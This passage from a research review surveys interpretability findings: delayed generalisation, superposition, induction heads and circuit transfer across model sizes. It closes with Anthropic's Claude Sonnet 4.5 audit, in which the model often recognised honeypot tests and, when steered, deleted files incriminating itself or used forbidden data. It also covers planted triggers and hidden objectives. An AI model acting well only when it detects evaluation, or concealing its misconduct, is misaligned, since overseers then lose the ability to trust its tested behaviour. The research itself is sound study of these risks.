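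A late jump in accuracy doesn't guarantee that the intended circuit has formed. When He and colleagues added questions that used the reserved facts only as the second step, the accuracy curve looked like grokking, but the model reached its answers without the correct bridge in its middle layers. It later failed to combine new facts with old ones. Models with the intended circuit did better. After fine-tuning on 2,000 new facts, they could use a new fact as the first step of a question, but when it was the second step, they found the bridge and still couldn't answer. He and colleagues conclude that the grokked model had not fully mastered the logic of combining facts. They also warn that their results may not extend to ordinary transformers.

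### Delayed grammar in small language models

Pretraining, the main stage in which a language model learns from text, lacks most of the conditions for grokking in small networks. The model sees most of its text about once, so each batch is largely new and the training loss is close to a measure of generalisation. Training and test examples also aren't cleanly separated, because the content of a test question may occur in the training text in other words. Varma and colleagues add that a language model learns spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else through many circuits that vary widely in learning speed and efficiency. Their explanation of the sharp jump requires a gap between one fast, inefficient group of circuits and one slow, efficient group, which they don't expect in language modelling.

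To look for something comparable, researchers have to define "memorised" and "generalised". Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, used pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. From each pair they extracted the phrase containing the contrast, here "this sketch" or "this sketches". They counted a pair as exposed if either phrase appeared word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise.

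They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights for 2,000 steps and tested them every 100 steps. The delay is the time between a model reaching 80% accuracy on exposed pairs and reaching it on unexposed ones. These are the results for three training runs of the 60-million-weight model.

| Grammatical pattern | Delay in steps |
|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, version 1 | 500, 200, 100 |
| Determiner and noun, version 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
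| Subject and verb, version 1 | 500, 300, 400 |
| Subject and verb, version 2 | 300, 900, not reached |
| Irregular past participles | 500, 600, 500 |
| "There is" constructions | 500, 400, 400 |

Muckatira and colleagues excluded the pattern with no delay from further analysis. They had compared the other five with 1,000 random splits of the same sizes, which rarely produced delays as long. The six patterns came from an original set of 67, many of which were unsuitable because the models learned them too early or never reached 80%, so these delays may not be typical of grammar.

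The random splits rule out chance, but other explanations remain. The words in phrases that occur in the training text are probably more common, and a model early in training handles common words better whether or not it has seen the exact phrase. A pair also counted as exposed if its phrase occurred at any point in the 2,000 steps, even after the model had started getting the pair right.

Muckatira and colleagues also examined how the models represented grammar. For each pair, they subtracted the final-layer activation for the ungrammatical sentence from that for the grammatical one, and called the result a concept vector. They averaged the vectors from exposed pairs into a single direction and tested how well it separated the two kinds of sentence in unexposed pairs. The separation generally improved during training. The gains were clearest for determiners and nouns, the first subject–verb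 pattern and "there is" constructions, while the second subject–verb pattern stayed closer to chance. After the delay, the individual concept vectors also varied along more independent directions than early in training, so grammar did not simply become one clean direction that a probe could find. In modular addition, by contrast, the finished network concentrated on a handful of frequencies.

### Delays in a seven-billion-weight model

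In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined OLMoE, a much larger model with seven billion weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Li, Fan and Zhou compared ten copies of the model saved at equal intervals during pretraining, using texts and benchmark questions on mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry.

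They counted a text as memorised from the point where its loss was low and stayed within 0.05 of its final value. They counted a question as generalised from the point where the model answered it correctly with at most one later error. Because the saved copies of the model were poor at following instructions, they first lightly fine-tuned each one. They then grouped texts by when the model memorised them and questions by when it generalised, and matched text groups with question groups that had similar content.

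OLMoE reached a low loss on different texts at different times, without a single jump like the toy network's, and its improvement on related questions tended to come later. Li and colleagues call this local grokking. In the four matched pairs they plotted for mathematics, accuracy rose after the loss on the texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts that the model had memorised later.

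However, the sharp rises are partly a result of the method. If you select questions that the model answers correctly from a certain point on, their average accuracy has to jump at that point. The comparison can still show whether the jump comes after the loss levels off, but only roughly, because the saved copies seem to be about 120,000 steps apart. Muckatira and colleagues object that the fine-tuning makes it unclear whether the delay comes from pretraining at all.

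The word "memorised" is also misleading. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a text can level off before the model has seen it, which earlier studies might have called generalisation. They repeated part of the analysis on a model with 55 million weights, trained on about 25 billion tokens. At Song and Ye's rate of 0.785 bits per weight, which may not hold for this architecture, that model could store only one bit for every 580 training tokens. Its low loss must therefore come mostly from regularities in the language rather than stored text.

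### The same phenomenon or a looser analogue?

The four sets of experiments use the same two words for quite different things.

| Experiment | Memorised | Generalised | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | Training pairs almost all right | Unseen pairs almost all right | About 8,600 epochs |
| He and colleagues | Training questions fitted | Reliable two-step answers about reserved facts | About 900,000 steps |
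| Muckatira and colleagues | 80% on exposed pairs | 80% on unexposed pairs | 0 to 900 steps |
| Li and colleagues | Low, steady loss on a text | Correct answers to related questions | Varies by group |

He and colleagues observed grokking in the original sense, but in an unusual architecture trained repeatedly on a fixed set of invented facts. The pretraining results resemble grokking less closely. In the grammar experiments, the training loss fell throughout, from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000, so the model never went through a period when it had finished fitting its data but still failed on new examples. Neither pretraining study has shown a memorising circuit giving way to a generalising one, which is the core of Varma and colleagues' explanation. "Delayed generalisation" would be a more accurate name for what these studies found. Their findings are not a reason to expect that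 a large model whose training loss has levelled off is about to gain a new ability.

### Can internal measures foresee new abilities?

In the toy network, restricted and excluded loss changed long before accuracy on unseen pairs did. A similar measure for large models would help developers prepare for a dangerous ability before it appeared.

Li and colleagues propose measures based on OLMoE's routing. They list the experts that handle a text at each layer and define the distance between two texts as the number of changes needed to turn one list into the other. If one text goes through experts 3, 7 and 2 and another through 3, 7 and 5, the distance is one. Among memorised texts from the same subject, this distance fell during training, while distances between mathematics and code showed no steady trend. The within-subject distance had a correlation of between −0.93 and −0.98 with benchmark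 accuracy. In mathematics and code, training loss correlated much less strongly with accuracy.

These figures don't show that routing can predict an ability. Li and colleagues calculated them from at most ten copies of the model, all saved after accuracy had begun its lasting rise. During such a rise, anything that changes steadily will correlate with accuracy, including the number of training steps. The measure might still be a way to follow progress already under way with little computation.

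The bridge that He and colleagues studied is a better example of advance warning. It appeared consistently about 700,000 steps before the answers became reliable, and it could be detected by knowing which intermediate result to look for, without knowing how the model computed it. But it could mislead. The model that bypassed the correct bridge gained the ability without showing this signal, and models tested on new second-step facts produced the bridge but still lacked the ability.

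Sometimes a finer measure of behaviour gives a similar warning of improvement without access to activations. For the first determiner–noun pattern, Muckatira and colleagues measured how much more probability the model assigned to the grammatical sentence than to the ungrammatical one, on a logarithmic scale. This margin rose from −2.34 at step 200 to −0.82 at step 400, while accuracy was still below 50%, and reached 0.23 at step 500, when accuracy was 70%.

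All these measures concern abilities that the researchers chose in advance and could test. Before testing larger primes, Song and Ye forecast where grokking would stop, but they were working with one task and had measured the learning times of many small models. Neither pretraining study forecast when a language model would gain an ability. Developers who want such a forecast would need to name the ability, find a signal that precedes it in several earlier models, and count how often the signal appears but the ability doesn't follow.

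## Which other small-model findings hold in larger models?

Modular addition is one of several small-model results that researchers have looked for in larger models. They have studied three others for longer: superposition, the copying circuits called induction heads, and the circuits for a few simple language tasks.

### Superposition in a toy network

Researchers proposed superposition to explain why so many neurons respond to unrelated things. They could not easily check the idea in a real model, because nobody knows what a real model's features are. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, got around this by inventing the features. Each input to their network is a list of numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent (zero) with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into fewer numbers and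 then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of features and h is the shorter list. Each column of W is the direction for one feature. The same weights turn h into x′, a reconstruction of x. The constants b are adjustable, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training reduces the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

In the smallest case, the network has to store two features in one number, h. It can store only the first feature, or it can store both by adding the first to h and subtracting the second. Storing both gives wrong outputs only when both features are present. If the first feature is 0.7 and the second is absent, h is 0.7 and the outputs are 0.7 and ReLU(−0.7) = 0, which are both right. If the features are 0.7 and 0.4, h is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong.

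Let *p* be the probability that each feature is present, and suppose the two features are equally important. If the network drops the second feature, its best guess is that feature's average value, and the expected error is p/3 − p²/4. If the network uses the same number for both features, the expected error is p²/3.

| p | Error if it drops the second feature | Error if it shares the number |
|---|---|---|
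| 0.9 | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing becomes the better option when *p* falls below 4/7, and for features that are present 1% of the time, its error is about 100 times smaller. At that threshold, the best weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, like water freezing, and their trained networks showed a similarly sharp switch. The switch depended on how rare the features were, their relative importance, and the ReLU. Networks without a ReLU never shared, because without it the second output in the first example would be −0.7 instead of 0.

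The network had two numbers in which to store five features. When all five were always present, it kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. In larger networks, the features formed triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes.

Networks can also compute with shared neurons. Computing the absolute value of a number takes two ReLU neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features without sharing. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons on 100 features. When the features were rare enough, every neuron handled several of them, and the network approximated the absolute values of more features than it had neurons.

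Elhage and colleagues also thought that superposition would probably hold in real networks, as would the mixture of neurons with one meaning and neurons with several. They were much less sure about the geometry, which seemed to them "too elegant to be true", and about the way features developed during training.

### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

The toy network's behavior matched what researchers already knew about real networks. For example, the share of neurons that respond to several features grows in the later layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. Later features are more specific and therefore rarer, which should produce more superposition. But matching known facts is a weak test. Elhage and colleagues also suggested that if a model stores rare features as overlapping directions, searching for a set of directions, only a few of which are active at once, should recover them.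 They warned that this would be a major engineering problem for a large model, because it would require data from millions of neurons on billions of tokens and a dictionary perhaps a thousand times larger than the layer.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for this search. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied one to a one-layer transformer and found more than 4,000 features in a layer of 512 neurons. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained SAEs with up to 34 million directions on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on SAEs, says the method still worked when researchers scaled it to frontier models. By 2025, Anthropic had used a similar dictionary of features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

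The toy network pointed to a method that works, at least partly, on much larger models. This is good, though indirect, evidence that large models use superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes other ways for neurons to acquire several meanings. For example, random starting weights can assign two features to one neuron even when the layer has enough neurons to represent them separately. The survey also reports that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well on several common tests as fully trained ones. We therefore can't tell how many features a model has from the number of interpretable entries in an SAE's dictionary.

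Real models have also departed from the toy in several ways. In the toy, every feature has a single direction by design. Language models place months on a circle and numbers on a helix, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites further quantities that vary along curves. It is not known how common such features are. (Elhage and colleagues discussed features with several dimensions in an appendix, so they had considered the possibility.)

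The toy model's inputs also consist entirely of the listed features, so a complete dictionary would explain them fully. SAEs on real models leave some error, as the dictionary for GPT-4 did, and Google DeepMind sees no sign that this error is going away. The team also mentions superposition across layers, where a feature's representation is spread over several layers, which can't occur in a toy model with a single compressed layer.

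The pentagons found in toy models are a poor guide to feature geometry in language models, because they came from independent features and a particular objective. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a toy network with a slightly different objective puts its features into one large block instead of many small shapes, and correlated features produce clusters and rings.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses a similar toy network to explain why language models improve so regularly with size. If a model stores many features along roughly random directions in *m* dimensions, the squared overlap between two directions averages 1/*m*, so doubling the width *m* halves the interference. The toy network's loss fell at close to this rate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that across open language models, the fitted exponent for the fall in loss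 with width was 0.91 ± 0.04, where the theory predicts 1. At that rate, doubling the width would divide the part of the loss that depends on width by about 1.9. The match is close, but the comparison treats every token as a feature and examines only the final step, where the model turns activations into scores for tokens. It also doesn't show that interference causes the improvement, since other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent.

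### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. Suppose a story introduces someone called Ludo Farrant and later mentions Ludo again. Even if the name never appeared in its training data, a model can predict "Farrant" using two attention heads in different layers.

1. At the first "Farrant", a head in an earlier layer attends to the token before it and records that this token was "Ludo". Researchers call it a previous-token head.
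2. At the second "Ludo", the induction head looks for a position with the record "preceded by Ludo". It finds "Farrant" there and raises that token's probability.

The circuit needs at least two layers because the second head uses the first head's output. Researchers first described it in two-layer models and then looked for it in larger ones.

Whether two models have "the same" circuit depends on what has to match. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the first head of layer 3 to do the same job in two models. He proposes five axes along which a claim about one model might hold for another, with induction heads as his main example.

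| Axis | What two models would share | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Parts that do the same job | Found in models of various sizes |
| Position | The same layer or relative depth | Similar relative depth |
| Development | The same timing in training | Similar course of development |
| Relation | The same connections to other parts | Paired with a previous-token head |
| Configuration | The same geometry in weights or activations | No claim |

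The match on relation is partly true by definition, because a head without a partner would not count as part of an induction circuit, but the other matches are empirical findings. Trott suggests two reasons why induction heads recur so widely. First, their function is defined in terms of tokens, which every language model processes, rather than a concept that people brought to the analysis. Second, copying earlier sequences directly helps the model predict the next token, which is what it is trained to do.

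Trott tested two of the axes on heads that attend to the previous token. He used copies of Pythia models saved during training, at four sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine versions of each size that started from different random weights. He ran the models on short English stories and measured each head's average share of attention to the previous token.

Strong previous-token attention appeared at a consistent time in all four sizes, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variance. In larger models it developed slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher. The positions of these heads were less consistent. In the 14-million-weight model, they formed in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others, and their positions matched even less well across sizes. Trott measured only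 where the heads attended, not what they contributed to predictions.

Researchers have also claimed more broadly that induction heads explain in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Some induction heads match similar items as well as identical ones, which would help with this, but Trott notes that the extent of their role is still disputed. The copying mechanism is therefore better established in larger models than this explanation of in-context learning.

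### Circuits for particular tasks

In 2022, researchers traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed something to". The next word should be "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Some attention heads copy a name to the end of the sentence, others inhibit the repeated name, and a third group acts as a backup. Gao describes the circuit as very complex for such a simple behaviour, with over two dozen heads, and says it doesn't account for the MLPs.

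In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues, including Nanda, carried out the first major test of this kind of analysis on a much larger model. They studied how Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, answers multiple-choice questions. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, calls the result mixed because the standard techniques worked at that size, but the researchers only partly understood what the parts they found were doing. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. According to Trott, the circuits developed similarly at each size. He also cites this study among the evidence that many specialised circuits begin to form after 2 to 10 billion tokens.

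Neither study separated the effects of a model's size from those of its design. Venkatesh tried to do this by comparing Pythia, which uses standard attention, with Qwen2.5, a family of open models that use grouped-query attention. In standard attention, each head has its own queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and its own values, which determine what information it takes from there. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory.

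Venkatesh tested three models from each family on three tasks: completing sentences about Mary and John, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. He ablated one head after another, starting with the most important, until performance had fallen by 80%. The table shows how many heads he had to ablate. The fact-recall results include only facts that every model in the family recalled correctly.

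| Model | Names | Repeated tokens | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Qwen2.5-7B needed fewer ablations than Pythia-1.4B on every task, although it is five times larger. Venkatesh concludes that attention design predicts a circuit's concentration better than model size does. Most deployed frontier models use grouped-query attention or something similar, so he thinks they may be easier to analyse than researchers assume.

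The results count against the idea that circuits simply become more spread out as models grow. Neither family shows a steady increase across the three tasks. In Pythia, the number of heads for repeated tokens rises from 22 to 28, but their share of all heads falls from 5.7% to 2.7%, because the larger model has 1,024 heads and the smaller one has 384.

The case for attention design is weaker. The comparison includes only one model family for each design, and Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. He also asked the two families about facts in different formats. To isolate the effect of attention design, someone would have to train matched models with and without grouping.

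The counts may not be comparable either. As Venkatesh explains, ablating a shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it. Qwen2.5-1.5B has two such sets per layer, so ablating one affects half of the layer's heads, whereas an ablation in Pythia affects only one head. Some of the apparent concentration may come from disrupting more heads at once.

The location of these single points also gives reason to doubt that they are circuits for the tasks. In both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the critical heads for names and facts were in the first attention layer. Removing all attention from that layer reduced accuracy on facts by 97% and 93%, respectively. Ablating heads elsewhere did no harm, but this shows only that the first layer is unusually important. It may prepare information that nearly every task needs, like the transistors whose removal stopped Donkey Kong. Tests on unrelated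 abilities could settle this, but Venkatesh's main results don't include them.

The evidence on facts has further problems. When Venkatesh tested Pythia-6.9B on all the facts it knew, instead of the easier ones known to the whole family, the number of ablations fell from 93 to 4. The count depends so much on the choice of questions that it isn't a stable property of the model. He also reports a sharp transition in Qwen2.5 between 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, but he gives two figures for the smaller model, one ablation in his results table and eight in the text.

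On Trott's position axis, the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families differ. The most important head for names was in layer 8 of 12 in the smallest Pythia model, layer 12 of 24 in the next and layer 16 of 32 in the largest, or about half to two thirds of the way through each model. In Qwen2.5, it was in the last layer of the smallest model but the first layer of the other two, so its position in the smallest model would have been a poor guide to where to look in the next one.

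### Predicting a large model's circuit from a small one's

A more flexible approach is to learn which parts of two models correspond. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, cite work by Tigges and colleagues as evidence that models of different sizes use similar algorithms but carry them out with different components. If so, a small model's circuit should help predict a large model's once researchers have a mapping between their components.

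Their method first scores every attention head and MLP in the small model by its estimated importance for a task. A learned table of weights then converts the 528 scores for the 1-billion-weight Llama-3 model into 700 scores for the heads and MLPs of the 3-billion-weight model. To train the table, the researchers run the large model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one that changes the information the task depends on. They mix the two sets of activations according to the predicted scores, which range from 0 to 1. A head with a score of 0.9, for example, gets 90% of its normal activation and 10% of its corrupted one. Training adjusts the table so that the mixture reproduces the large model's normal output with as few high scores as possible.

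In the strictest test, the researchers train the table on five tasks, then use it to predict the large model's circuit for a sixth task from the small model's scores. They keep different proportions of the large model's parts, starting with the highest-scoring, and measure how much of its normal performance remains. Averaged over all proportions, a random table scored 0.25. For predictions from the 1-billion-weight Llama-3 model to the 3-billion-weight one, the predicted circuits averaged 0.44 over the six tasks, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the large model.

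The direct method sometimes barely worked in this model, so beating it is less impressive than it sounds. It scored 0.28 on the Mary and John task, 0.26 on addition and 0.25 on subtraction, which is at or near the level of a random table. Shao and colleagues suggest that the direct method works less well on larger models, and that the small model therefore gives a cleaner signal. However, on a multiple-choice task the direct method did much better on the 8-billion-weight model than on the 3-billion-weight one.

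The results for that task also show how the method fares with other pairs of models. Shao and colleagues divide the predicted circuit's score by the direct one's, which gives the Qwen2.5 pairs about 30%. But a random table would get more than 20% on this measure. The last column of the table below subtracts the random score from both, so that 0% means no better than random and 100% means as good as the direct method. (Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit sometimes does better than the whole model.)

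| Models | Random | Predicted | Direct | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

By this measure, the small Qwen2.5 models were a poor guide to larger ones, even when the larger model was only twice the size. If grouped-query attention made circuits as stable as Venkatesh suggests, one might have expected the small Qwen2.5 models, which use it, to be a better guide.

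Shao and colleagues tested whether the Llama-3 result depended on the small model by shuffling the small model's scores before using the table. Most results fell to near the random level. On one set of science questions, though, shuffled scores still gave 0.40, compared with 0.47 for the real ones, so there the table had mostly learned which parts of the large model are useful in general. They also tried matching layers by relative depth alone, the simplest form of Trott's position axis, with no learning. This did no better than a random table on any task.

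The method predicts which parts of the large model matter but not what they do. Its predictions could be accurate even if the two models use different algorithms, just as two networks can place numbers on the same circles and add them differently. Training the table also requires many runs of the large model, although the table can be reused for later tasks. Prediction often worked better from the larger model to the smaller, which is the less useful direction.

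### Are small models good research objects?

Researchers draw different conclusions from this record. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, have the most confidence in small models. They want regulators to require every company that releases a frontier model to also publish a small "analog" of it, trained on the same data and distilled from the large model (trained to imitate its outputs). They estimate that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost less than $100,000. Outside researchers could then develop safety methods on it, which Upadhyay and colleagues claim "reliably transfer" to the full model.

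The paper's best evidence concerns steering vectors. In one study, researchers including one of the paper's authors planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in Qwen and Llama models. They found a steering vector that suppressed the trigger in a model with 0.5 billion weights, then translated the vector for models with 1.5 and 3 billion. The trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 5% in both larger models. In another study, vectors from Llama-3 models with 1 and 3 billion weights had the same effects in the 8-billion-weight model as a vector found there directly.

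These successes suggest that a direction can carry over more easily than a circuit. But the largest step in size was eightfold, and the frontier model would have 20 to 200 times as many weights as the proposed analog. The second study found that representations of individual tokens are similar in models of up to 70 billion weights, but this isn't a test of steering at that size. Purpose-built analogs might also resemble their large counterparts more closely than the ordinary published models used in the cited experiments.

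Some of the paper's other claims don't match the works it cites. It says that small networks rely on superposition while larger ones gradually give each feature its own direction, and that the toy experiments measured this transition. But the phase change that Elhage and colleagues found depends on how rare and how important the features are. They listed as an open question whether superposition would disappear with scale. In their experiments with equally important features, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network stored, so the number of features per dimension stayed the same. Upadhyay and colleagues also credit Bricken and colleagues with finding a near one-to-one match between the features of models with 70 million and 1 billion weights, but that study examined a one-layer transformer.

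Google DeepMind's team takes nearly the opposite view and leaves toy models and very small language models, such as GPT-2 Small, off its list of promising settings for open-ended research, because it is too easy to end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It accepts that great projects can use such models, but wants a stronger case for each project, including a concrete task to test the result on. The team also thinks that when a model is very different from future systems, most findings about it aren't directly useful, and the main benefit is learning which research methods work.

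The history of superposition supports the team on both points, since the pentagons were a quirk and the most valuable result was a method. But the small-model finding about induction heads did generalise, and Elhage and colleagues correctly guessed in advance that their geometry was the doubtful part. So researchers can sometimes tell a quirk from a general finding before they scale up. Trott's explanation of induction heads suggests that a mechanism is more likely to generalise if it helps predict any text than if it depends on the details of an artificial task. Varying the toy model's objective and data also helps, since the shapes changed when researchers did this but superposition remained.

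Gao argues that studying a small model can help even if its circuits don't recur in larger ones. He thinks a fully interpretable GPT-1 would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2, because they would learn which patterns recur and could make their methods more efficient. His team at OpenAI trains new models with very few connections. He says they can explain a behaviour about as complex as the Mary and John task with roughly half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas each of the two dozen heads in the GPT-2 Small circuit has 64 channels. The model also still performs the behaviour when the team replaces everything outside the circuit with its average over the whole range of training text, which is a harder test than averaging over similar prompts.

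Gao acknowledges that this comparison is between models built to be simple and one that was not, though he expects researchers will be able to extend the techniques to existing models. He also says that the approach itself can't scale to frontier models. A critic replying to his essay doubts that any person could hold in mind all the detail a large model learns from the world, and adds that backup components make even partial explanations hard to trust.

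The kind of progress Gao hopes for has some precedent. Results from the toy network suggested searching for sparse directions, and the search then worked on a one-layer transformer trained on text and later on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. The analysis of GPT-J's addition similarly used ideas from work on modular addition. But in both cases the account became less complete as the models grew. Elhage and colleagues knew every feature in their toy network because they had invented the features, while nobody has a complete list for Claude 3 Sonnet.

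## What has been done with features in production models whose circuits are unknown?

AI companies already use features in models whose circuits nobody knows. Google has put probes for detecting misuse into Gemini, and Anthropic has steered a Claude model during its safety tests. The argument for doing this is that using a feature requires only a reliable link between the feature and a behaviour, which researchers can test directly. They can run a probe for cyberattack requests on labelled examples and count its mistakes, or compare a model's behaviour with and without a steering vector. Neither test requires knowing the circuit. The argument holds only if the test cases resemble the cases that come up in use.

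Google DeepMind's interpretability team made this case in December 2025, after disappointing progress towards full reverse-engineering. It wants researchers to check their work on proxy tasks, which are concrete tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal involving future ones. Examples are finding a goal that colleagues have planted in a model, or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. It also wants them to try simple methods first, such as changing the prompt, training a probe or reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop new methods only if these fail. One reason was the team's 2024 work on SAEs, in which it measured how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations with a given number of active features but couldn't say what a lower error was good for.

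A proxy task can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes out its intention to lie. It would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception. In a companion post, Google DeepMind accepts that interpretability is weak on completeness and precision, so it looks for uses that require neither. For instance, researchers might gather evidence that a model schemed on one occasion, without trying to prove that a model would never scheme.

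### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Anthropic tests its models with honeypots, invented scenarios that give a model a reason and an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model learns from company emails that a scan is about to expose its own misconduct, and that it could delete the files without leaving a record. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's published account of its tests, reports that the model took a misaligned action in none of 100 honeypots. But the model wrote that the situation looked like a test more than 80% of the time, and it might have behaved worse if it had believed the scenarios were real.

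Anthropic's researchers first looked for what had changed inside the model. They trained an SAE on activations from the middle layer and compared an early copy of the model from post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) with the final version. On several misalignment tests, the features that had strengthened most included ones for fake, fictional or machine-generated content and one for discussions of AI safety.

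The researchers then picked 14 directions that might help the model recognize tests. Ten were SAE features, including the ones that had strengthened. The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, they ran the model on "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtracted the second prompt's final activation from the first's. They then repeated the tests while steering the model away from one direction at a time, at every token.

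Steering away from any of the 14 directions made the model less likely to mention a test, but doing so led to misaligned actions for only some of them, usually in 1% to 5% of the honeypots. The table shows the results on three sets of tests, with the older Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison where Anthropic gives a figure.

| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, most effective steering | Claude Sonnet 4 |
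|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In the research sabotage tests, "a few percent" means one or a few responses out of 50. The early copy of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive, and with some directions its rate of misaligned actions in the honeypots rose above Claude Sonnet 4's.

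### Did the steering cause the misbehaviour?

In a narrow sense it did, since the unsteered model never deleted the files. It is harder to tell whether the steering removed a restraint that depended on recognising the test, or damaged the model so that it behaved badly for an unrelated reason. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty of such work.

To check for damage, Anthropic steered the model with ten randomly chosen SAE features, scaled to the same length as the ones it had picked. The random features reduced mentions of tests by less than the picked ones did, and the model took no misaligned actions in about 1,000 attempts (ten features on 100 honeypots). Strong steering in an arbitrary direction evidently isn't enough to make this model misbehave.

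The control is less convincing for the directions from prompt pairs. Anthropic gave all its SAE features a standard length, but not these directions, and according to Google DeepMind the most effective direction was one of them. It may have had a larger effect partly because it steered the model more strongly. The highest figure probably also overstates the effect slightly, because it is the largest of 14 results and Anthropic had tuned the steering strength to make the effects as visible as possible.

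Anthropic also examined whether the features matter when nobody steers the model. It used the early copy, which sometimes misbehaved without steering, and collected ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four SAE features predicted which ones were misaligned, but only slightly better than chance. Measuring the features on the prompt alone gave even weaker predictions. The features therefore seem to play some part in the model's ordinary behaviour, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

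The transcripts are ambiguous. When the steered model deleted the incriminating files, it didn't reason about it first, which is unusual for misaligned behaviour in these scenarios. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have made the model take every available action, or may have weakened its reasoning. In another scenario, the steered model used private data marked "do not use" and wrote that this broke the rules, so it had at least noticed the problem.

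Some directions may also combine recognising tests with behaving ethically, so subtracting them would remove both. Anthropic thinks this unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the texts that activate the SAE features refer to good or bad conduct, but it can't rule it out. A better check would use a model whose original behaviour is known. Google DeepMind points out that researchers can now train open models to recognise evaluations, and then test whether steering restores the behaviour they trained in.

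Anthropic and Google DeepMind interpret the result differently, and Anthropic's reading fits the figures better. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains some of the improvement over earlier models but not all of it, because even the most effective steering left Sonnet 4.5 no worse than Claude Sonnet 4. Google DeepMind says the original tests measured evaluation awareness rather than alignment, and that steering revealed misalignment about 8% of the time. That 8% depends on the direction, the steering strength and the scenarios, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave with real users. It does show that Anthropic couldn't take the original 0% at face value, which is useful to know in an audit. Anthropic learned this even though it says it doesn't yet understand the mechanism.

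### Finding a planted objective

In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, nobody knew how the model would behave if it didn't recognise the tests. Earlier in 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by giving a model a hidden objective. Four teams of researchers, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the model.

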